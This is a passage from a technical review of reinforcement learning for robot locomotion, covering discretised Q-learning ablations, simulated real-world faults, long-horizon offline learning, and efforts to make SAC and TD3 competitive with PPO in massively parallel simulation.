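| Cheetah Run (6) | 788 | 603 | 648 | 172 |
| Walker Walk (6) | 957 | 948 | 967 | 389 |
| Walker Run (6) | 713 | 585 | 738 | 119 |
| Quadruped Walk (12) | 924 | 739 | 812 | 168 |

SGQN had the best average on four tasks, came within 1.1 per cent of the best on three and was 3.4 per cent behind on Walker Run. It also beat a bang-bang version of PPO on all seven tasks where PPO produced results, although the limit of one million steps disadvantages on-policy methods such as PPO.

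Nooranbakht and colleagues then checked whether the selective grid had caused the improvement, and found that it had not. On average, the Q-values of a joint's nine bins differed by only 0.5 to 2.9 per cent, so every bin passed the 85 per cent test. The grid grew from three bins to seven to nine on every task, just as it would have with uniform growth. To find out what did matter, they changed one part at a time on four tasks, with five runs each:

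| Version | Fish Swim | Hopper Hop | Quadruped Walk | Walker Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGQN | 718 | 254 | 927 | 713 |
| No removal of bins | 726 | 255 | 928 | 710 |
| Uniform growth | 718 | 254 | 926 | 713 |
| All nine bins from the start | 722 | 252 | 818 | 684 |
| Softmax exploration | 508 | 0 | 250 | 547 |

Starting with all nine bins lowered the average on Quadruped Walk and Walker Run, mainly because two of the five runs failed on Quadruped Walk and one failed on Walker Run. A coarse start therefore seems to make training more reliable. But starting with five or seven bins slightly improved Walker Run and worsened Hopper Hop, so the best starting grid depends on the task.

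The exploration rule had the largest effect. SGQN normally takes the highest-valued bin and occasionally picks one at random. The softmax version chooses bins with probabilities that depend on their values, which works poorly when those values are almost equal. With two bins valued at 50 and 49.5 and a temperature of 5, for example, it would choose the better one only 52 per cent of the time. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not tune the softmax version, and an earlier implementation with softmax did learn Walker Run.

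The theory of short time steps predicts such small differences, but these Q-values are averages over many states and may hide moments when the choice of action matters more. Metz and colleagues saw such moments in their hopping robot, whose Q-values were nearly flat across actions while it was in the air but differed sharply when its foot was on the ground.

The experiments do not show why SGQN beat GQN and DecQN, which also start with coarse actions and explore at random. SGQN made one training update per environment step, while the other two made one every eight steps. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not run GQN at the higher rate or test SGQN with three bins throughout. They also did not tune DecQN or investigate why it scored so low after its strong results in 2022.

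## Simulation experiments that vary noise, delay and task length

Most of the simulated robots described so far had exact sensors and motors that responded instantly, which no real machine has. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, including delays, unreliable sensors, scarce data and safety limits. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) added eight of these to a simulator, so that researchers could switch on each one separately and set its strength.

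Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran their experiments on four tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and walking with a two-legged robot, a quadruped and a humanoid. The learners were two actor-critic methods with distributional critics, DMPO and D4PG, which extends DDPG. The researchers tuned both methods on the fault-free tasks and trained each one five times per setting, for 30,000 episodes. They left out SAC and PPO because of the environmental impact of thousands more runs. The results show how much each fault hurts two value-based learners, but not whether it hurts them more than it hurts PPO.

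### One fault at a time

Delays in actions and observations quickly lowered the scores. With a delay, the latest sensor readings no longer form a complete state. If sensor readings arrive three steps late and commands take effect three steps late, the result of the next command also depends on the six commands before it. An engineer can add those commands to the state, but for a humanoid with 21 torques this adds 126 inputs.

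Delayed rewards did much less harm. Scores fell markedly only when the delay reached about 100 steps, except on the humanoid, where they fell sooner. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that a learner can still trace a delayed reward to the action that earned it, though this is harder for a humanoid.

Final scores also fell when sensors froze at their last reading or dropped out and sent a default value. Brief freezes did less harm than brief dropouts, although the robot loses the same information in both cases. This is probably because a joint angle from one step ago is close to the true angle, while a default value can be far from it.

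Adding state variables that contained only random noise had little effect in experiments by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. Both methods still reached their best scores on three of the four tasks, though the two-legged robot learned slightly more slowly. The quadruped has 78 state variables and 12 action dimensions, compared with 18 and 6 for the two-legged robot, yet it learned faster because it is more stable, so the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to how hard a robot is to control.

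Changes to the robot's body were more serious. Many D4PG policies trained on one body failed completely when the researchers changed a property such as limb length or joint friction. Training on a different body in every episode, a technique called domain randomisation, slowed learning, and wider variation slowed it more.

### Mild faults in combination

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues then switched on all these faults together. In the mild version, actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors and motors had a little random noise, each sensor had a 1 per cent chance of sticking or dropping out for one step, and the state had ten meaningless extra variables. The robot's body also varied slightly between episodes. Each of these faults on its own had left the scores close to their best. The average scores, out of a possible 1,000, were:

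| Task (action dimensions) | D4PG, no faults | D4PG, mild | D4PG, medium | D4PG, severe | DMPO, no faults | DMPO, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (1) | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 | 859 | 464 |
| Two-legged robot (6) | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 | 978 | 474 |
| Quadruped (12) | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 | 998 | 568 |
| Humanoid (21) | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 | 788 | 1 |

With all nine mild faults present, D4PG kept 79 per cent of its score on the quadruped, 52 per cent on the two-legged robot and 11 per cent on the humanoid. If each fault had reduced the score by 5 per cent and the losses had multiplied, each robot would have kept 63 per cent. A method that copes with delay alone and with noise alone can therefore still fail on a robot that has both. Neither learner had any special way to handle the faults, such as a memory of past commands, so other methods could score higher.

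### Noise in the training targets

Kobayashi's rule for ignoring extreme training targets is part of an algorithm called PQAC (pseudo-quantised actor-critic). PQAC passes the target and the current estimate through a smooth staircase and learns from the difference between the results instead of the raw gap. In one form of the rule, this difference is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{l=1}^{4}\big[\sigma_l(\text{target})-\sigma_l(\text{estimate})\big]$$

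Each σ*ₗ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around its own level, and the levels are evenly spaced between the lowest and highest values the critic has recently predicted.

If values range from 0 to 100, the levels are 20, 40, 60 and 80. With a current estimate of 50, a target of 55 gives a difference of about 0.057, a target of 100 gives 0.495 and an outlier of 500 gives 0.5. An ordinary update would be 90 times as large for the outlier as for the target of 55, but this rule makes it only about 9 times as large. PQAC combines this rule with another that shrinks the update when the estimate is near the top or bottom of the range.

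Kobayashi trained every method 28 times per task. A single curve, which only limits extreme values, did not improve the scores enough. Four curves worked better on both a running robot and an arm that pushes an object. With 9 or 19 curves, the running robot improved little further and the arm did worse.

To test larger action spaces, Kobayashi gave the simulated Ant robot three joints per leg (12 action dimensions) and the snake-like Swimmer 15 segments (14 action dimensions). The standard learner, which differed from PQAC only in using ordinary updates, solved neither task. PQAC learned steadily on both and was clearly the best method on Swimmer. A variant of SAC reached the highest scores on Ant, but its training was very unstable.

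Since only the update rule changed, noisy targets seem to explain much of the standard learner's failure. Kobayashi argues that a policy with more joints behaves more randomly, which makes its returns more varied and harder to predict. The comparison with SAC is less clear because PQAC's critic estimates the values of states, like PPO's, while the SAC variant's critic rates individual actions. Kobayashi attributes the SAC variant's instability to false slopes in its critic, but did not test this separately.

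### A billion recorded steps

Noise and delay make each decision harder, while a longer task lengthens the chain of bootstrapped estimates, along which errors can add up. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data and larger networks could overcome this buildup of errors. Their programs learned only from recordings (offline reinforcement learning), had to reach any goal on request, and earned a reward only on arrival.

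The four tasks came from OGBench, a set of simulated robot problems. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to requested positions. In two others, the arm solves 20-button and 24-button versions of the puzzle "Lights Out", in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. Solutions can take thousands of steps.

The recordings showed scripted robots doing random things, such as moving cubes or pressing buttons in any order. Park and colleagues used between 1 million and 1 billion recorded steps per task. They gave the programs exact positions instead of camera images, and chose test goals that resembled situations in the recordings.

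The experiments included four standard methods. Flow behavioural cloning only imitates the recorded actions. IQL learns Q-values without evaluating unrecorded actions. SAC+BC is SAC with a penalty for deviating from the recorded actions. CRL learns which states tend to follow an action and does not bootstrap.

None of the four methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion recorded steps, and every method scored zero on the eight-cube task. More data often made little difference. After one million training updates on the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded 15 per cent of the time with a million recorded steps and 19 per cent with 10 million, 100 million or a billion. With the largest dataset, it solved one of the five test puzzles 95 per cent of the time but never solved the other four.

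Park and colleagues then made the SAC+BC networks up to 35 times larger. The largest had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. The increase in size helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them, and sometimes made performance worse. They also tried transformers, more flexible policies, ten critics instead of two, smaller learning rates, slower target networks, larger batches and training for five times as long. Several of these changes helped in the maze, but none came close to solving the other three tasks.

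The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, on recordings made by the same scripts, so faulty code or poor recordings are unlikely explanations.

### The combination lock

To isolate the effect of length, Park and colleagues built a task like a combination lock. It has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, each with two buttons. The correct button moves the program one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The program loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the end, so it must learn the correct button for every state.

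They compared ordinary DQN with a version that used 64-step returns. A multi-step return adds up *n* real rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

With *n* = 1, this is the ordinary one-step target. On the longest lock, the value of the first state depends on a chain of about 4,096 estimates with one-step targets, but only 64 with 64-step targets. If each target were off by 0.01 in the same direction, the first state's value would be off by about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets.

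Both versions have the same correct Q-function, so neither has a harder function to learn. Ordinary DQN's success fell faster than the other version's as the lock got longer. The two versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's Q-values were much further from the true values. These errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks, smaller learning rates and slower target networks gave little or no improvement.

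The errors are largest in the first state, where pressing the wrong button loses only 1 point. Even a small difference between the errors for the two buttons could therefore reverse their ranking. Near the end of the lock, a wrong button loses thousands of points because the program has to start again.

This test favoured multi-step returns in one respect. Each learner trained on the data that suited it best, which for the 64-step version meant sequences of 64 actions that were either all correct or all wrong. Real recordings mix correct and wrong actions, so a 64-step target can undervalue a correct action because of a wrong one that came later. Longer returns also include more of the randomness in the rewards.

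### What shorter horizons achieved

Park and colleagues then tried several ways of shortening the horizon on the robot tasks. The simplest was to give SAC+BC multi-step returns, with *n* = 25 on the puzzles and 50 on the other tasks. Another was to split the policy into a high-level policy that proposes a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and a low-level policy that chooses actions to reach it. In the most basic version, both policies only imitate the recordings.

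Their own method, SHARSA, adds a Q-function that rates subgoals. It samples 32 subgoals from the high-level policy and picks the one with the highest Q-value, which a low-level policy trained by imitation then tries to reach. With subgoals 50 steps apart, a 1,000-step task needs about 20 bootstrapping steps. The training target uses the Q-value of the subgoal the recording reached next instead of the maximum over possible subgoals, which avoids one source of overestimation. Double SHARSA also uses Q-values to choose the low-level actions.

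With a billion recorded steps and after one million training updates, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | Best standard method | SAC+BC | SAC+BC, multi-step | Two-level imitation | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| 20-button puzzle | 20 | 19 | 20 | 4 | 93 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle | 17 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 56 | 59 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 62 | 5 | 82 | 19 | 48 | 59 |

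In the maze, multi-step returns raised SAC+BC's success rate from 5 to 82 per cent with the same network and data. They did not help on the puzzles at this point in training, although they scored above 90 on both puzzles in later chunking experiments by Li, Park and Levine. On the cubes, imitation with subgoals did as well as SHARSA, so the gain came from splitting the policy, not from better values.

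SHARSA and double SHARSA were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all. They also needed a lot of data. On the 20-button puzzle, SHARSA scored 0 per cent with 1 million recorded steps and 77 per cent with 10 million.

### Other explanations for the failures

Longer tasks also have more states. A puzzle with 16 buttons has 65,536 patterns of lights, one with 20 has about a million and one with 24 has about 17 million. The standard methods may therefore have failed because there was more to learn, not because the chain of estimates was longer. The lock results are ambiguous for the same reason. The best evidence against the number of states as the explanation comes from comparing methods on the same task, where that number is the same for both. Ordinary and 64-step DQN can be compared this way, as can the two versions of SAC+BC in the maze.

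Another possibility is that the Q-values were good enough but policy extraction, the step that turns values into actions, failed. In an earlier paper, some of the same researchers had found that this step can limit offline learning more than the values do. Park and colleagues reply that they had removed this limit by testing more flexible policies and using 100 times as much data. The lock results also support their view, because DQN has no actor there and only compares two numbers.

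Wrong values are enough to cause failure on a long task, as the lock experiment shows, but on the robot tasks the way a method chooses actions also mattered. When Park and colleagues replaced SHARSA's sampling with an actor that follows the critic's gradient, performance dropped, especially on the puzzles. The puzzle lights are either on or off, so a gradient between the two means little.

The reliance on recordings is another reason for doubt, because a program that learns offline cannot correct overrated actions by trying them, as a robot that practises can. In the 2020 experiments of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, D4PG learned all four tasks by practising but failed on every one when it had only recordings. In his 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park defends the use of recordings by arguing that it removes the problem of exploration. If Q-learning fails with almost unlimited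 data and exact observations, he sees little hope for it with less. His argument about data is reasonable, but it does not show how much practice would correct the errors.

The results may also have little relevance to walking. Park and colleagues' robots earned a reward only at the goal, so the reward's value had to propagate back through the whole task. ANYmal earns rewards at every step and looks only about two seconds ahead. The essay's claim covers only problems that need more than roughly 100 meaningful decisions. Accumulated error is therefore a better explanation for failures in long assembly or navigation tasks than for a robot's failure to learn to walk.

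Park also argues that long horizons affect PPO and similar methods less, because they can add up many real rewards from fresh experience, although this increases random variation. He points out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in board games, video games and language models, did not rely on one-step Q-learning, but he calls this evidence anecdotal. The experiments did not include PPO, which cannot learn from fixed recordings.

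### Building long paths from short ones

Multi-step returns shorten the chain of estimates by a fixed factor, so it still grows in proportion to the task. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, tried to make it grow far more slowly. If every action has a predictable outcome and the only reward is for arriving, the value of a goal *d* steps away is γ*ᵈ*. The best route from *s* to *g* can be no longer than a route through some point *w*, which gives

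$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g)$$

The two sides are equal when *w* lies on a shortest route. With a discount of 0.999, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of about 0.37. The halfway point has a value of about 0.61 from the start, and the goal has the same value from the halfway point. Multiplying the two gives 0.37. If each round of learning doubles the length of the routes whose values are known, ten rounds are enough to cover 1,000 steps.

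Values can still be inaccurate with fewer rounds, because multiplying two estimates that are each 1 per cent too high gives one that is about 2 per cent too high. Transitive RL therefore gives more weight to short routes during training. Choosing the best *w* among all possible states would also cause severe overestimation, so the method considers only points on the recorded route between *s* and *g*, and replaces the maximum with a softer preference for high values. Two earlier methods that used the same inequality without these restrictions succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time.

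Park, Oberai and colleagues compared the method with one-step learning and with Monte Carlo learning, which takes the number of steps in the recording as the distance and does not bootstrap. With a billion recorded steps, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | One-step | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 47 | 97 |
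| 24-button puzzle | 13 | 37 | 51 |

Transitive RL did about as well as multi-step returns with the best *n* for each task, but it doesn't require an engineer to search for that *n*. The comparison left out the eight cubes because no method made real progress on them without a two-level policy.

Transitive RL picks random points along a route, so it does not always split the route evenly or learn the short pieces before the long ones. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) repeatedly halves each recorded route until it reaches single steps, whose value is known to be γ, and then trains on the pieces from shortest to longest.

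The method relies on predictable outcomes, which is a more serious limitation for robots. Suppose a short route across loose gravel works half the time and ends in a fall otherwise. The recordings that reach the goal show a short distance, so a preference for high values makes the route look better than it is by favoring the lucky attempts. *GTRL* (2026) addresses this by adding an ordinary one-step update, which averages over the states that can follow an action. That brings back some of the step-by-step bootstrapping that Transitive RL had removed. Park, Oberai and colleagues also leave open whether the approach can work with general rewards, such as ANYmal's nine weighted terms, which do not reduce to a distance from a goal.

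## Simulation experiments with default and repaired settings

Nearly every team that taught robots to walk in massively parallel simulation after Rudin and colleagues used PPO, although walking should suit value-based learning better than a 24-button puzzle does. *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* (Raffin, 2025) examines why. Raffin, an engineer who trains real robots directly, wanted one algorithm that could learn in simulation and then continue on the robot, but PPO needs too much data to keep learning on a real robot.

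### A joint range of nearly four full turns

Raffin tested a simple task in the simulator Isaac Sim, in which the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, had to follow a commanded speed on flat ground by setting twelve joint targets 50 times a second. PPO, with the tuned settings that came with the task, reached an average return of about 30 in five minutes. A return above 15 means the robot has almost solved the task. SAC with its default settings never improved, however long it trained. Neither did TQC, a relative of SAC that learns a distribution of returns.

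When Raffin watched the simulation, the robots were making huge random movements. The control program multiplies each network output by 0.25 and adds it to the joint's resting angle. The task allowed outputs from −100 to 100, so a single command could set a joint's target angle 25 radians from rest, or almost four full turns.

The declared range made no difference to PPO. It draws each output from a normal distribution that starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all its first outputs lie between −3 and 3, which is within 43 degrees of the resting angle. Even after training, fewer than one output in a thousand fell outside −5 to 5, so PPO was using less than 5 per cent of the declared range.

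SAC passes its samples through tanh, which squashes any number into the range −1 to 1, and then scales the result to the declared range. If SAC starts with the same spread as PPO, half of its first commands are for joint movements of more than 840 degrees. Only about one output in 42 lands between −3 and 3, and the chance that the outputs for all twelve joints do so at once is roughly one in 3 × 10¹⁹. The replay buffer can therefore have held almost nothing that resembled standing, let alone walking.

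Raffin first cut the action range to 3 per cent of its original size. The return became slightly positive but remained far below PPO's. He then gave SAC a network like PPO's and a much smaller starting temperature, which made it explore less, and SAC learned the task. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 6 for PPO. SAC's results varied between runs, and its final return was a little lower than PPO's. The trained robots also tended to hold one leg in the air.

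The same oversized range turned up in many other papers and code bases. Raffin thinks that it worked for PPO partly by accident and that it discouraged people from trying anything else. The researcher Nico Bohlinger also pointed out to him a practical reason for keeping the range wide. The joint controller produces torque in proportion to the gap between the target angle and the actual one, so a policy can produce high torque, for example to recover from a shove, by setting a target angle the joint cannot reach.

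### Tuning for minutes instead of samples

In the second part of his account, Raffin replaced the guess of 3 per cent with a measurement. He recorded the outputs of a trained PPO policy and set each joint's limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The new ranges were 3.0 to 5.8 units wide, down from 200, and many were lopsided.

He then automated the tuning with a search program that tried 100 combinations of settings in about ten hours. It scored each combination by its return after five minutes of training, regardless of how much data the run had used. The best settings included layer normalisation and a larger network. They also lowered the discount from 0.99 to 0.983, which shortened the horizon to about 59 steps, or 1.2 seconds. With these settings, SAC made about three training updates for every 100 new steps, whereas engineers who tune it to save data usually make at least one per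 step.

With these settings, SAC learned faster and the robot stopped lifting its leg. The settings also worked on five other robots on flat ground, after Raffin had measured new limits for each family of robots.

Rough terrain was harder for SAC, which climbed down steps on some attempts and did nothing on others. It never learned the "inverted pyramid", probably the hardest terrain, because its random movements never produced a successful step to learn from. Independent noise cancels out at 50 decisions a second, as Tallec and colleagues had shown. Raffin instead held each noise sample for ten time steps, and the robot partly solved the terrain. Adding up three real rewards before each bootstrapped estimate let it solve the rest.

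PPO kept a slight lead. Raffin suspects that engineers had tuned the reward weights to suit PPO, but he did not test this by changing them. Each of his curves comes from three runs on a single machine. The repair also required a working PPO policy to supply the limits and ten hours of search to find the settings for a task that PPO learns in minutes.

### Time-outs, and limits that need no PPO

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) removed the need for a trained PPO policy by computing the limits from the robot itself. They divided the distance between a joint's resting angle and its soft limit (set a safety margin inside the mechanical stop) by the output scale. A joint that rests 0.5 radians from its lower limit and 1 radian from its upper one, with a scale of 0.25, gets the range −2 to 4. Using the mechanical stops themselves, which gives wider limits, produced worse results.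 Some versions of the simulator's code set the limits too narrow, at −1 and 1, which at the same scale allows a joint to move only 14 degrees from rest.

Even with correct limits, how widely SAC explores at first depends on its starting standard deviation. With a starting value of 1, about 58 per cent of its first commands fall in the outer half of the range. Sabatini and colleagues start at 0.15, which cuts that share to about one in 4,000. Early episodes then last longer, so the critic trains on some balancing before it trains on many different falls.

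Another failure comes from how the program handles the end of an episode. The simulator stops an episode after a fixed time, 20 seconds in Raffin's task, even if the robot is walking well. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step and the discount is 0.97, so continuing to walk is worth about 33 points. If the program records the time-out as a fall, the target for the last step is 1 instead of about 33. When every episode runs its full 1,000 steps, this affects only one step in a thousand, but a training batch of 8,192 steps still contains about eight wrong targets.

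PPO can correct for this during data collection by adding the estimated value of the final state, because it uses the data immediately and then discards it. SAC keeps the step in its replay buffer and learns from it many times, so a correction computed during collection becomes outdated as the critic and the policy change. The simulator also returns the state after it has reset the robot, which is the wrong state to bootstrap from. Sabatini and colleagues therefore store the last state before the reset and recompute its value at every update.

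The third failure they name is that reward spreads slowly on rough ground, where one bad step can end an episode, so they use five-step returns.

They tested the repaired SAC on rough terrain with five quadrupeds, which have 12 action dimensions, and two humanoids, the Unitree H1 with 19 and the G1 with 37. They kept the reward functions that engineers had written for PPO. SAC matched PPO's final return on the quadrupeds and exceeded it on the humanoids. The paper describes this as a single configuration, but only the quadrupeds shared one. Its appendix lists a different entropy target for the humanoids, and separate entropy settings for PPO on them too.

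SAC still took longer to train. For every 196,608 new steps, it made 200 updates with a larger network, while PPO made 20. Its results also varied more between runs than PPO's, and some G1 policies scored well while moving unnaturally. On their project page, Sabatini and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap to "a handful of fixable bugs, not a deep algorithmic mismatch".

### Humanoids in fifteen minutes

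In *Parallel Q-Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to beat PPO's training time. They saw that with 10,000 simulated robots, a replay buffer of one million steps is fully replaced every 100 steps per robot, so its data is almost as recent as PPO's. Their system collected data, trained the critic and trained the actor in three parallel processes, and it learned faster than PPO on six benchmark tasks. They gave each robot a different amount of exploration noise, from 0.05 to 0.8, instead of tuning a single value. DDPG worked better than SAC in this setting.

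*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) dropped the separate processes and kept the rest of the idea. It combines TD3 with parallel simulation, a distributional critic, tuned settings and training batches of 32,768 steps. It solved a range of tasks from HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid problems, in under three hours on one graphics card. Earlier algorithms had failed many of the suite's tasks after 48 hours. FastSAC, which applies the same changes to SAC, was faster than ordinary SAC but unstable.

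Later the same year, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) repaired FastSAC in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* by adding layer normalisation, combining the critics differently, reducing exploration and weakening the regularisation of the weights. In 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, they trained the G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1, to follow speed commands. The simulation varied friction and mass, delayed the robots' actions, included rough ground and pushed the robots at random. PPO was much slower under the same conditions, and it struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds.

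FlashSAC, whose network design limits how far the critic can move, uses few updates and large networks. Kim and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated robots and kept ten million steps in the replay buffer. Their networks have 2.5 million parameters, roughly ten times as many as FastTD3's. When they varied one setting at a time, larger batches, larger networks and fewer updates all shortened training.

The FlashSAC experiments cover more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. On 25 of these tasks, which are simulated on GPUs, FlashSAC trained for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million, so PPO used about three times as much compute. FlashSAC matched or slightly outperformed PPO on the 15 low-dimensional tasks, such as quadrupeds and arms with grippers. On the 10 high-dimensional tasks, such as humanoids and robot hands, it was clearly better in both final return and training time.

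Kim and colleagues attribute this to the data. After training a robot hand, they found that the replay buffer covered a much wider range of finger movements and object positions than fresh experience from the final policy. They argue that PPO, which trains only on fresh experience, would need far more data to cover a high-dimensional space. The comparison shows a difference in coverage on one task, but not that coverage caused the difference in scores, since FlashSAC differs from PPO in many other ways.

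All the GPU tasks shared one configuration except for the discount. The tasks with a single simulated robot needed a different configuration, with smaller batches and one update per step, so the claim of one configuration again applies to fewer tasks than it seems to.

### Where the recipes disagree

These methods all learn a Q-function from replayed data in parallel simulation, and they stabilise it in incompatible ways:

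| Recipe | Normalisation inside the critic | Value used in the target | Distributional critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastTD3 | none | minimum of two critics | yes |
| FastSAC, repaired | layer | average of two critics | yes |
| SAC of Sabatini and colleagues | none | minimum of two critics | no |
| FlashSAC | batch, plus rescaled weights | minimum of two critics | yes |

Some of the conflict disappears when layer normalisation and the choice between minimum and average are considered together. In the FastTD3 experiments, Seo and colleagues found that layer normalisation slowed training without much gain, and that the minimum was generally better without it. In the FastSAC experiments, much the same team found that layer normalisation helped on harder tasks that used all the joints, and that the average then beat the minimum. Normalisation and the minimum both reduce overestimation, so a critic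 with both may be too pessimistic.

Results on the amount of noise are harder to reconcile. FastTD3 first recommended noise of up to 0.4, but later work by the same team found 0.01 to 0.05 best on a different set of humanoid tasks. FlashSAC holds each noise sample for a random number of steps, usually few and occasionally many, and learned more slowly without this. It was much less sensitive to the target amount of randomness, with similar final scores at five values from 0.05 to 0.25.

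Limits on the action range, the cause of Raffin's failure, are not always necessary. Seo and colleagues also derive their ranges from the joint limits, but they report in a footnote that FastSAC and FastTD3 trained stably without any limits once the rest of the setup was in place. They keep the limits for safety on new robots and suggest removing them if a robot cannot produce enough torque. *FastDSAC* drops the tanh squashing and keeps the actions in the training target close to the policy's average action. In that paper's tests on four humanoid walking tasks, FastSAC's performance rose quickly and then declined, although its designers thought they had fixed this instability.

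Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WarpSAC* that such contradictions arise because the best safeguards depend on how much data the robot can collect. When data is scarce, the replay buffer lacks many actions, and the critic needs safeguards to avoid overestimating their values. With thousands of robots, the buffer already contains those actions, and the same safeguards mostly prevent the critic from fitting their values.

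The experiments used FlashSAC with three added switches. One samples recent experience more often than old experience, another turns off weight rescaling, and the third replaces the pair of critics with a single one. The experiments covered 67 tasks, some with slow simulators that supply little data and some with fast parallel ones.

Favouring recent experience helped in almost every setting, most of all in small networks. On a humanoid running task with the smallest network, it raised the return from 210 to 467. With little data, rescaling the weights gave the best final scores on three of four representative tasks. With plentiful data, training without rescaling did as well or better, although its advantage shrank as the networks grew. A single critic was best on a set of manipulation tasks but less reliable than two critics for a G1 robot on rough ground. Choosing among these options according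 to the amount of data improved the score averaged over training by 4.5 per cent on nine low-data tasks and 23.1 per cent on fourteen high-data ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments support it only in part. The low-data and high-data results come from different simulators with different robots, so the amount of data is not the only difference between them. When Wu and colleagues switch off "normalisation", they remove weight rescaling but keep FlashSAC's batch normalisation, so their results do not help decide between layer and batch normalisation. They also compare the minimum of two critics with a single critic, not with an average.

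### How far settings change the ranking

Most of the comparisons so far test a team's own method against a baseline, and the team has an incentive to tune its own method harder. Two comparisons from November 2026 come from people with no stake in SAC or TD3, and PPO performed better in both comparisons.

Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman (2026), in *QTOP*, trained a simulated G1 to copy a large, varied collection of recorded human movements. Each method had 200 hours of graphics-card time and two training runs. The SAC implementation was an optimised version for RSL-RL, the library that Sabatini and colleagues also extended. An AI agent had 100 training runs to improve FastTD3's settings and could also rewrite its code. On movements that the robot had not practised, the average position error was 46 millimetres for standard PPO, 55 for SAC, 69 for FastTD3 and 42 for the team's own extension of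 PPO.

Peschl and colleagues report that SAC worked without much tuning but stopped improving well before PPO did. The FastSAC results are compatible with this because Seo and colleagues trained robots on individual movements, such as a dance, and found that their methods matched or beat PPO. A method can learn one movement fastest and still end up performing worse across thousands. Peschl and colleagues also measured how often different movements pushed the networks in opposing directions during training, and found more conflict in the critic than in the actor. This conflict should do the most harm where the actor follows the critic's slope, although they did not test this. They also did not try FlashSAC.

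*LocoMuJoCo (2026)* used one settings file for all three algorithms on the H1, with 13 recorded movements and five runs of each. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080, though the robots stayed upright for about the same length of time with each. Sharing a settings file may not make the comparison fair, because settings that suit PPO can work poorly for SAC, as Raffin's ten-hour search showed.

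PPO is also sensitive to its settings. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality (2026)* trained PPO on 160 artificial control problems whose best possible score was known in advance, half with one common optimiser (the routine that adjusts the network's weights) and half with a close variant. That change alone made the variance of the results differ by a factor of 2.6, far more than chance would explain. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems (2025)*, PPO settings that worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking failed at parallel parking until the researchers changed the learning rate, batch size, buffer and training time. Raffin found that one of his two PPO programs learned nothing without normalised observations, because its last layer started with the wrong weights and produced actions about three times too widely spread.

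In the largest study of this kind, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on recorded data, using ten algorithms, 114 datasets and almost a million hours of GPU time. No algorithm was best across the board, and tuning often changed the ranking. On 49 datasets, the value-based method IQL overtook BCQ, another value-based method, only after both had been tuned. Tuning also made plain imitation, which often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons, much more competitive. These results do not transfer directly to robots that practise in simulation, but they show that rankings of untuned methods are unreliable.

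*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces (2026)* still cites Henderson and colleagues' 2018 warning that results in deep reinforcement learning depend heavily on hyperparameters. In its own tests, robots that have to balance, such as Hopper and Walker2d, generally learned better with more exploration noise, so even a careful default will suit some robots better than others.

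### Bugs, or a method that needs too much care?

Raffin's case supports the view that value-based methods failed in parallel simulation for trivial reasons. An action range of −100 to 100 is unrelated to bootstrapping or the number of dimensions, and any algorithm that uses its full declared range would have failed. The time-out error is also a bug. *Speeding Up SAC with Massively Parallel Simulation* (Shukla, 2025) is a useful check because its simulator supplied sensible action ranges and rewards from the start. A fairly standard SAC, with tuned update ratios and batch sizes, trained faster than a tuned and more heavily optimised PPO on two of four manipulation tasks. On a third, in which a humanoid moves a box, the result depended on how the episodes were reset. PPO solved the easiest task 50 per cent faster than SAC.

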